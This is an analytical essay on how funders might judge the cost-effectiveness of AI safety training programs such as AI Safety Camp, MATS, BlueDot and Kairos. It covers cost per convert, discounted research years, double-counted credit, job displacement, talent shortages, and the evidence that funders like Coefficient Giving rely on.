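An established researcher cost the fund about $80,000 a year. Arb distinguished between "pushing" people into the field by training them and "pulling" them in with paid positions. Training is a one-time cost and a salary recurs, but the people a program trains need salaries too. The funder of the training gets their research for free if a company or a government pays them, but if the same funder pays, the new researcher's project takes money from another project. Arb tentatively concluded that creating a researcher was slightly better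 than funding a typical existing project. Ryan Kidd of MATS called the comparison a false equivalence, since a funder can't pay established researchers unless someone has trained them.

The same calculation for BlueDot's 2022 course gives a figure near the low end of Arb's range. At £440 per student, the 342 places cost about £150,000. That is about £7,500 for each of the 20 alumni BlueDot believes it converted, or about £13,700 each if it converted only 11.

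None of these figures includes participants' time. At about a hundred hours each, 100 camp participants put in 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. With 5 to 10 converts, that is six months to a year of work per new researcher. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, which draws on interviews with some participants, attributes about 35% of the camp's value to participants testing whether the work suits them, and only 15% to the research itself. People who find out that it doesn't suit them have learned something useful, but they raise the cost per convert.

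### How much research a convert does

A new researcher might stay for one year or thirty. The Center for AI Safety has a unit that accounts for this, the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (models' resistance to inputs designed to fool them). A professor's year counts as 10 units, and an engineer's or PhD student's as 0.1.

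In the comments on Arb's report, its lead author, Holton, assumed that each convert costs $30,000 and does ten such years of research. That gives 333 years per million dollars. Another reader objected that the Center discounts future research by 20% a year, so a year of work counts as 0.8 if it happens next year and 0.64 the year after. Ten years of research then add up to

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.5

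and even an endless career would add up to only 5. Holton accepted the correction. Because the Center gives engineers so little weight, Holton also assumed that half the converts become scientists and ignored the rest:

333 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 75 years per million dollars

Holton added that converts take time to start doing research, and that a three-year delay would halve the result again. The original figure of 333 had seemed close to the Center's own estimate for ML Safety Scholars, but the corrected figure was not.

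The ten-year career is a guess, but at this discount rate it affects the result less than the cost per convert does. Someone who leaves after three years still contributes 2.4 of the 4.5 discounted years. The 75 would become 375 at $6,000 per convert and 38 at $60,000, the two ends of Arb's full range. The weights also affect the result a lot. The person Arb described as a typical convert was a PhD student, whose research would count for a tenth as much as a scientist's until graduation.

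### Programs that mostly speed people up

Discounting is also a way to value getting people into the field sooner. If starting a year later makes a career worth 20% less, getting five people in a year sooner is worth as much as converting one. If BlueDot's course saved a year for each of the 85 people it thinks it sped up, that would be worth 17 conversions. Adding these to the 20 it claims would bring the cost down to about £4,100 per conversion or equivalent.

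Cost per convert is a particularly poor measure for MATS. In a reply to Arb, Kidd explained that MATS emphasizes acceleration because researchers take a long time to train and often need to apprentice with one of a few mentors. MATS recommends that applicants complete BlueDot's course first, so many are already on their way into the field. An alumnus of both MATS and AI Safety Camp guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. If that is true per participant, MATS couldn't match the camp's cost per convert even by converting everyone it admitted.

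MATS's budget also leaves out the time its mentors volunteer. If experienced researchers are what the field lacks most, that time could be worth more than anything the program pays for. Kidd has proposed judging programs by their cost, the mentor time they use, and the speedup they provide. Mentoring can also help the mentors. Kidd reported that several, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, credit MATS with helping them learn to lead research.

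Of the 647 people in Clay's data, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards. The second figure is probably too low, because some of the 647 were still in their first fellowship. Clay thought so many repeats might be inefficient. A commenter replied that a fellowship is a paid career change with a mentor, and some people need six months for that instead of three.

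If someone needed two programs to become a researcher, the cost of adding that researcher is the sum of what both programs spent on them. A funder who credits each program with a new researcher counts the same person twice, which makes the cost per researcher look half as large as it is. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by crediting each program with its average contribution over every order in which the programs could be added. If both were necessary, each gets half the credit.

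Kidd considers such shares of credit hard to work out in practice, and they require knowing what each program would have achieved without the other. Kidd would instead judge each program by how well it does its own stage of the work, and give more money to the stages that hold people up. An organizer of AI Safety Camp rejected the idea of stages, because people join the camp at very different points in their careers and some return after leading a project there. Shares of credit are also a poor guide to which programs to cut, because if a researcher needed both programs, closing either one would lose that researcher's entire contribution.

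### Whether someone else would have filled the job

Even a real conversion may add nothing to the field if the alumnus takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. If half the camp's converts displaced someone in this way, Arb's middle range would double to between $24,000 and $60,000 per additional researcher. The displaced candidate may find another job in AI safety, but could displace someone else by taking it.

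Laura Thomas-Walters found no information from any of the 17 programs in the 2026 audit on displacement, meaning whether alumni took jobs that other candidates would have filled. The closest evidence came from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer had not been considering the person placed. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers at the time of each hire who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied.

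How much displacement there is depends on whether the field is short of people or of jobs. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of writing on the question. Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026, though some would be completing a second fellowship. The review found shortages of senior researchers who could supervise them, and of experienced operations staff and grantmakers. John Teichman of MATS reached similar conclusions from interviews with hiring managers. Because few people are available to supervise, employers look for researchers who can already work independently, which rules out many fellows.

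Kairos, which supports university groups and runs research training, argued in April 2026 that the largest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists, the people who run programs and organizations. Kairos also trains generalists, so it has an interest in this claim, but Żurek likewise found that generalist openings can draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Research openings reportedly attract dozens of qualified people.

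If so, displacement is probably common in junior research jobs and rare in the roles that employers struggle to fill. But the evidence is thin, because Żurek had been involved in AI safety for only four months, relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, and found no reliable recent count of the people working in the field.

The number of jobs also isn't fixed. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the same funder, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years but have too few advisers to find and vet projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could fund dozens or hundreds of full-time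 positions in a year. So a shortage of junior jobs looks temporary, if the money arrives and there are enough senior people to lead the new teams.

### Screening candidates and founding organizations

Programs can be useful to employers even if they add no researchers. Employers can infer from a competitive fellowship that someone has passed a demanding selection and worked under a mentor for weeks. Thomas-Walters accepted this point from a commenter and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* estimates from interviews that about 30% of the camp's value comes from this kind of signal. If screening is the main benefit, though, a shared application and a good work test might provide much of it for less money than a fellowship.

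The displacement concern applies less to alumni who found organizations, because they create jobs instead of taking them. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organizations. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research after attending MATS in early 2023, said in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the program gave him time to develop a research agenda and a place to find his first team members. By the time of Arb's report, AI Safety Camp's organizers listed four alumni with jobs at Apollo, in addition to two of its founders.

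Hobbhahn also credited personal grants, encouragement from other researchers and the philanthropists who provided Apollo's starting capital. Those donors might otherwise have paid for jobs elsewhere in the field, so Apollo's payroll may overstate the number of positions it added. According to its founder, Timaeus is a case of acceleration. An average cost per researcher obscures such cases, because the founder of a successful organization counts the same as its most junior employee. But Żurek guessed that only a few of the organizations founded each year achieve much, so a program may not produce another Apollo.

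### What funders rely on

Coefficient Giving's team for this kind of work gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Part of its public evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25% of respondents. Only six people (2%) named MATS, which was still small in the years the survey mainly reflects. The funder warned that it had found respondents partly through the organizations it was evaluating, and that respondents may have been thinking of its grantees because they knew who was running the survey.

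The CEO's letter repeats MATS's own figure that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A footnote discloses that the CEO's wife works at MATS. Kidd has said that the funder also investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail, but never published the investigations. Kidd thinks these investigations may be better than an outside assessment, because few evaluators have the technical knowledge to judge safety research. That may be true, but other donors can't check the assumptions or use the results.

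Another Coefficient Giving fund has used a measure much like Arb's. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) explains that the fund judged several career-advising and fellowship programs, across many causes, by how many career changes they could bring about for their budget. The fund did not publish the threshold programs had to meet. It also found that applicants tracked their results in very different ways, and it is considering shared standards.

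In 2026, Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. The announcement cites a "shallow retrospective" that identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs. An AI agent searched for all past participants, and staff checked each match by hand. Kairos attributes a large fraction of these careers mainly to its own work, partly because many of the people had attended no other organization's programs. Other programs can't share the credit for those people's careers, but they might have entered the field without Kairos.

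Thomas-Walters wrote that Kairos had raised the money based on this retrospective, but the funder's reasons aren't in the announcement. Neither are the number of past participants or the cost of their programs, so outsiders can't calculate a cost per person. Dividing $50 million by 80 wouldn't give that figure, because the grant pays for future work, including new workshops and an incubator for new organizations. At Arb's figure of $80,000 a year, $50 million would pay about 310 established researchers for two years.
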